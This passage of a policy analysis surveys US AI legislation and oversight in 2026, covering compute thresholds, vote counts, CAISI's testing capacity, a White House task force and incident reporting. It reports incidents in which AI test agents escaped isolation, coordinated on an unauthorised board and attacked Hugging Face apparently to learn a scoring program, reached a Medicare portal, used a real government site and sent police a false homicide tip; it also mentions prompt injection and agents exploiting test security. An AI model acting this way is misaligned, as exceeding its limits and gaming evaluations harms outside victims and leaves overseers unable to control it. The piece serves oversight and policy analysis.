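The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Either definition could be hard to apply. A model may beat most people at written tests and still fail at ordinary office work, so whether it met the first definition would depend on which tasks officials counted. Nobody can safely run a direct test of whether a model meets the second.

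The sponsors' early summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower bar. It included systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition is closer to what most researchers mean by AGI, and developers could dispute whether it already covers existing models.

The bill would affect executives as well as their companies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that prison sentences could apply to certain company decision-makers who recklessly break the law. An executive might accept a fine as a business expense, but not 20 years in prison. The threat would be credible only if prosecutors could show which system had exceeded the legal limit.

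### A model between the two thresholds

Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) by the number of tokens in its training data, then by six. A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

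Suppose Northlake, the invented developer, trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is more than three times the Sanders-Casar threshold but only 36% of the FRONTIER Act's. Northlake would have to stop work under the Sanders-Casar bill but would have no obligations under the FRONTIER Act. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, was about this size, so the pause would apply to models well behind the current frontier.

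The FRONTIER Act also counts operations used after the original training run for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good results. If Northlake used another 7 × 10²⁵ operations on this work, the total would be 1.06 × 10²⁶, and the Act would apply to the same model.

### The November rewrite

After the midterm elections, Trahan began to revise the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would let states adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, which the original would have prohibited. They say it would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

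Courts might then have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one. If California required incident reports within 15 days and the federal deadline were 30, California's rule would clearly be stricter. Courts would find it harder to compare a state law that required more frequent audits but allowed less qualified auditors.

Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts in June to pressure Trahan over preemption. She still kept a ceiling in the July bill, so the election probably did more to change her position. With Republicans in control of the House, she needed Obernolte's party to pass a bill. From January, Democrats will be able to pass one there without Republican votes. But Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and without his support the bill may attract fewer of the Republicans it would need in the Senate.

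### Counting the votes

Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. If every Democrat supports a bill and every member votes, the party still needs Republican help for three votes:

| Vote | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
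| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |

An override would therefore need a quarter of the Republican senators but less than a fifth of the House Republicans. For every Democrat who votes no, one more Republican must vote yes. Some Democrats have just won in Kansas, Mississippi and South Carolina, according to Wiblin, and may be reluctant to support a measure as drastic as Sanders's ban.

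Wiblin names Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn as Republican senators who have led efforts to act on AI. Even if all three supported the same bill, Democrats would be one vote short of ending debate and eight short of overriding a veto. Blackburn might not join the others on a bill that sets a federal floor and lets states go further, because her proposal combines protections for children and creators with preemption of state laws.

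Narrower bills have a better chance. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed letting victims sue when AI agents hack them. Lieu wants companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown after certain catastrophes. Wiblin thinks supermajorities may support such "kill switches", as well as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, though he admits the evidence is less clear than for chip controls.

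A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House could help find those votes. More than two dozen members had joined by December. Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer lead it with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who in 2025 saw the danger of self-improving AI as a reason to beat China.

Supporters also have little time, because every bill that has not become law expires when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Trahan, Sanders and Casar will then have to reintroduce theirs, and committee leaders will have to agree on who handles them. According to Lau and colleagues, Semafor reported that some incoming chairs were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

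### Bills that Congress has to pass

A measure that would fail alone may pass as part of a bill that funds the government or authorizes defense programs. Congressional leaders negotiate a final text, and each chamber then usually votes on the whole text. A senator who dislikes one AI clause would have to vote against the entire defense bill to stop it. Trump would face the same choice, since a President can't veto one clause and sign the rest.

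Chip controls have come close to becoming law this way in the pending defense bill. A clause on frontier models would be harder to add, because party leaders agree about China but not about regulating American developers. Leaders can also keep out a measure the White House wants, as they did with preemption in the previous defense bill.

Wiblin suggests using a spending bill to fund CAISI properly. Congress could also use one to bar the Justice Department from spending money on its task force against state AI laws. Such limits usually expire with the spending bill, so Congress would have to pass them again every year. A determined President could also refuse to sign the bill and accept a government shutdown.

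### What voters said

Polls show wide support for regulating AI, but most do not cover the rules in these bills. In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Hendrix reports that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans agreed. Respondents could have given that answer because they were worried about deepfakes, without having thought about frontier models.

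Wiblin says that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if this slows development. His figure matches a 2025 Gallup poll for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technological competition with China. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" together, so some respondents may have been thinking mainly of their personal data. Unlike many polls on regulation, though, Gallup's did mention a downside of the rules.

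Crowell & Moring and Lau and colleagues both report that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll considered AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the Democratic victory. The poll result and Wiblin's ranking can both be right, because a voter can call several issues major factors. But the poll combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters cared about the models.

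### Data centres and frontier rules

Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres in 2026, but these votes do not show that the same people want federal audits of frontier models. People can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI, such as concerns about electricity bills, water supply or noise near their homes.

The same difference appears in Congress. In November, 73 senators voted to advance the permitting and electricity bill, whose sponsors included Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican. No proposal to regulate frontier models has had comparable support in a Senate vote. A senator can support lower electricity prices and still want American developers to build as fast as they can.

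Some politicians deliberately link local opposition to data centres with AI safety. Sanders's March 2026 bill, S. 4214, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). This would use local anger to create pressure for national safety rules. William Lawrence, a newly elected Michigan Democrat, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development.

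Restrictions on data centres could slow AI by limiting computing power. But they would not require a developer to test a model or report an accident, and a company that was denied permission in one county might build in another.

### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to influence Congress. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helped found that supports AI safeguards. These are early fundraising figures, and both sides had more money available by November.

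Campaign spending could matter even when the favoured candidate loses. A legislator who sees millions of dollars spent against a colleague may avoid the issue, even if no one has spent anything in their own district. Such caution is hard to detect in polls and voting records.

Scott Wiener, who supports AI regulation and wrote SB 53 as a California state senator, still won a House seat in San Francisco. He wants similar federal requirements, with independently verified standards and fines. But his district is heavily Democratic, so his victory doesn't show how a supporter of frontier AI rules would do in a close race.

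### What states could do next

States could act before Congress does. Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and will hold 30 governorships. They also won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Wiblin wants California to take much stronger steps as a stopgap, and Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced a plan to regulate AI in September, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

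Trump can't veto a state law, though he can sue over it or try to withhold federal money. A state order to delay a model would invite a stronger legal challenge than a disclosure rule, since the order could affect customers across the country. The Supreme Court has allowed California to set conditions on products sold there even when this changes how businesses elsewhere operate. But it has said that a state may not discriminate against interstate commerce or, in some cases, burden it far more than the local benefit justifies. A requirement that applied equally to every developer selling in California would therefore be easier to defend than an attempt to control models that companies train and use entirely in other states.

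## Does government know enough, and can it act in time?

A law that lets officials suspend a dangerous model is useful only if they learn about the danger in time. They can test models themselves or rely on companies to tell them what went wrong. In 2026 the federal government had a small testing office, and no general federal law required developers to report accidents.

### CAISI's tests, staff and budget

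The Biden administration founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, which FedScoop describes as a turn away from "safety". MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* relayed the view that its core mission would continue. The office still tests models, but NIST now also expects it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same people therefore look for faults in American models and help promote them abroad.

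By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that companies had not yet released. NIST doesn't separate tests done before release from later ones, so the total doesn't show how often officials could have warned a company in time.

CAISI's agreements with developers exempt evaluators from the usual terms of service so that they can try to break a model's safeguards, and let them share results confidentially (NIST 2026). CAISI also leads a group of experts from the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institutes of Health and the Energy, Defense and Homeland Security departments. One of CAISI's tools generates attacks on an AI agent, keeps the ones that work best, varies them and tries again. The effort needed to find a successful attack measures how secure the agent is. CAISI found that ordinary security tests often overstate how safe models are against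 an attacker who adapts.

NIST does not publish how many people do this work. According to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, the office has six small teams and 17 assignments from the administration's AI Action Plan. None of the teams was hiring on 30 September 2026, although NIST officials had asked their advisers in March how to recruit AI researchers faster. The teams may have been full, or the office may have lacked money for more staff.

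The only available figure for CAISI's budget comes from a commercial blog post, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, which puts it at $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years. At the roughly $400,000 that Anthropic offers for entry-level jobs, that would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computers. The draft that became the FRONTIER Act proposed $100 million a year for CAISI.

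Britain's AI Security Institute has put its own budget at about £66 million a year, at least eight times CAISI's. It can also exceed the usual civil service pay limits to attract specialists, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The comparison somewhat understates U.S. capacity, because the NSA and the Energy Department pay for their own experts and CAISI has a cooperation agreement with the British institute. More money would let CAISI test more thoroughly, but neither it nor the British institute can force a developer to hand over a model.

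### Expertise in Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice and stopped funding it in 1995, when Newt Gingrich and the new Republican majority were cutting government. In 23 years the office produced about 750 reports, ranging from quick responses to long studies that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Committee leaders requested the reports, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. This made it harder for either party to dismiss the findings as the other side's propaganda.

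Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told Transformer that congressional aides now tell him, "my boss wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. Companies often fill the gap with briefings. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the old office's annual budget of $45 million in today's dollars. Much of Meta's and Google's share probably concerned other subjects, but the companies can still afford to explain AI to Congress more often than it can pay to check their claims.

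Congress has rebuilt part of this capacity. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology team that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing". Kosar and Hammond's colleague Zach Graves have proposed reviving the old office, which Graves thinks would now cost close to $100 million a year. Congress could also pay for more committee staff, or for an office that specialises in how to design regulations.

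Permanent staff who can answer a question within days may be more useful for AI than long studies, which could be out of date by the time a board approved them. Fellowships already place technologists in members' offices and are cheaper, but critics say too many have links to the industry. Kosar thinks the main obstacle is political. Congress can fund its own advisers as much as it likes, but voters tend to think it has too many staff already.

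### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to advise him on AI in general, not only superintelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the FTC, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Defense Secretary Hegseth are members, and David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside government, according to Hindustan Times.

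The charter reportedly covers AI's risks to banks, energy, transport, agriculture, water and emergency services, as well as civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. The task force must also consider whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards.

The White House's AI task force has 120 days to report to Trump. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. However, Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that it began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February.

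At that first meeting, members asked the President's science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and control of the models themselves. They also set up committees. Michael leads the one on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Members discussed no new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

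By 4 December the task force had published no interim findings. It had met the companies that signed the September accord and agreed dates with them, including a 31 January target for a committee of each company's board to review compliance. The White House also repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", CNA reported, but it published no evidence for this.

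Representative Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, complained to CNN that the task force lacked a lasting strategy backed by authorisation from Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Trahan has her own bill to promote, but she is right about the legal position. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". No statute requires the notification they demanded. Clayton says the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, so enforcement would depend on powers those agencies already have.

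On 5 November the Justice Department announced an internal task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to act as its contact with Clayton's group, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The task force could make prosecutions more consistent, but it gives prosecutors no new offence to charge.

### What companies are supposed to report

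On 16 October, the day after the task force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which could reveal a weakness before it causes harm.

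The practices include limiting an agent's internet access to approved sites, keeping evidence of what it did, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in a test's security. The ninth is to notify the government.

The definition leaves out attacks in which an outsider takes control of an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads. The agencies treat these as ordinary cybersecurity problems. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga objects that this leaves a gap, and that the agencies wrote for developers and neglected the organisations the developers' agents reach. His company sells security services to such organisations, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but they do need to know what happened whether or not someone hijacked the agent.

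Even a willing company may not be able to explain an incident fully. Participants at a NIST workshop in May pointed out that ordinary monitoring tools can miss a change in an agent's behaviour. Investigators can also struggle to reproduce what an agent did, because the same system may respond differently the next time, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

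Companies also have reasons to say little. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report would state what engineers knew and when, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps anyone trying to prevent the next accident. The task force's structure makes this problem worse. Michael, who is designing the reporting system, also wrote the Pentagon's case for labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Ferguson's FTC is investigating several leading developers. Aviation handles a similar problem by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports. Pilots who report unintentional violations can usually avoid a penalty. The task force could recommend a comparable system for AI companies.

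### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to an August report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked.

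Paul Christiano, who was CAISI's head of safety from 2024 to 2026, thinks the agents' conduct came close to an attempted takeover. According to the summary of his lectures in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test, but two main escalations were missing because they did not treat humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. Christiano still advises CAISI and now also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the government shares one of its best-known experts with the company whose agents carried out the attack.

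Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI didn't realize until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. The public heard quickly because the victim noticed and disclosed the attack. OpenAI and two research groups, METR and Redwood, published their findings on 26 August. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes such investigations as voluntary and too limited to answer every important question. OpenAI notified European Union authorities, but California officials said the attack didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

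Other organisations waited much longer for news. AI agents reached systems including the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that pays the country's public health benefits. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May.

Anthropic had a similar delay with a false tip about a homicide that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The company didn't notice for 72 days, and the police heard about it in early October. Because much of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have done little if it ran only from when the company found the problem. Better monitoring, or a duty to check an agent's outside communications soon after a test, would have helped more.

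The federal government was among those affected. Hoefer recounts that between May and August, Anthropic's agents were supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form but used the real State Department website when the copy failed to load. The department processed none of the 20 incomplete visa applications that resulted, and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode and disclosed it publicly in October.

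From July to October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing, about half of which involved an outside party. The Mitiga executive thinks the true total is above 80, though his count is informal. GovAI finds that the public learned of recent incidents mainly from the companies involved, the victims and evaluators, even in places that already had reporting rules.

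### How long federal responses took

The table lists the main federal responses of 2026 with the events that preceded them. The last column estimates how much the length of tasks AI systems could do would have grown between the event and the response, if it doubled every 120 days.

| Event | Federal response | Time between them | Binding? | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview from the public, April | Order on testing frontier models, 2 June | One to two months | No | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
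| Amazon tells officials of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, 11 June | Export order, 12 June | 1 day | Yes, for 18 days | Almost none |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | White House accord, 29 September | 75 days | No | 1.5 times |
| Hugging Face discloses the attack, 16 July | Incident practices, 16 October | 92 days | No | 1.7 times |
| House members introduce the FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Still pending on 4 December | 134 days so far | Only if enacted | 2.2 times |

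The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had released an earlier draft in June, so the bill was not simply a response to Hugging Face. If it lapses with this Congress on 3 January 2027, it will have been pending for 164 days.

Officials acted fastest when they used an existing law against one company. They needed no agreement from Congress or the rest of the industry, but they acted on disputed evidence. Measures meant for every developer took months, and the ones the administration finished were voluntary.

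These lags don't include the time before officials or the public learned of a problem. If officials heard about an incident 84 days late, as Australia did, and then took 75 days to respond, the total delay would be 159 days. At the same rate of progress, AI systems could by then handle tasks about two and a half times as long as they could when the incident happened.

### What time horizons measure

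The growth estimates are based on METR's time horizons. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models usually succeed less often as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model's predicted success rate falls to 50%.

METR's January 2026 table gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later:

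log₂(320 ÷ 60) ≈ 2.4 doublings in 9 months, or one every 3.7 months

In March METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure by the full 20% and didn't change the older model's, the doubling time would be 4.3 months. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have also estimated it at about four months, with the institute using a stricter standard of 80% success. METR's January estimate, covering models since 2024, was shorter, at 89 days.

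These figures have serious limits. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it put an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The four-month rate is therefore an extrapolation for the months in the table. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable to work alone, and METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

A model that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily more dangerous. A model with a short time horizon could help someone with one harmful step, while a more capable model might do no damage because its developer had isolated it properly. Rules also go out of date at different rates. A hacking test that separated strong models from weak ones in April might be too easy by December, but a requirement to keep test agents off the open internet would still make sense. Congress can take longer to pass that kind of rule,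 as long as it acts before an accident happens.

### Whether shocks produce law

Many people who expect government to matter more in future think a shock will be the cause. The events of 2026 partly support this view. Officials who had opposed regulation responded to Mythos and Hugging Face within about three months, but they mostly chose voluntary measures, and their one binding order against a model lasted only briefly.

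American drug law shows how a shock can produce lasting regulation. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing whether it was poisonous. It killed more than 100 people. No law required such a test, and officials could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed a version that required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938, and the requirement still applies.

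Gun control shows that even a terrible event may not be enough to get a law passed. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. President Obama supported wider background checks for gun buyers, and polls found that about nine in ten Americans did too. In April 2013 the proposal won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

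Both cases began with an outrage and a proposal that was ready or nearly so. The drug bill's supporters overcame their opponents, but the background-check bill's supporters did not. There is now a detailed draft of frontier AI rules, the FRONTIER Act, but it has less in its favour than either earlier proposal had. Nobody is known to have died in the Hugging Face attack, the President opposes regulation, and Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate.

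The nearest recent parallel to the drug law is the AI Overwatch Act, the pending chip bill that the Nvidia scandal helped revive. But that bill already had wide bipartisan support, and it would be much harder for a shock to create such support from nothing.
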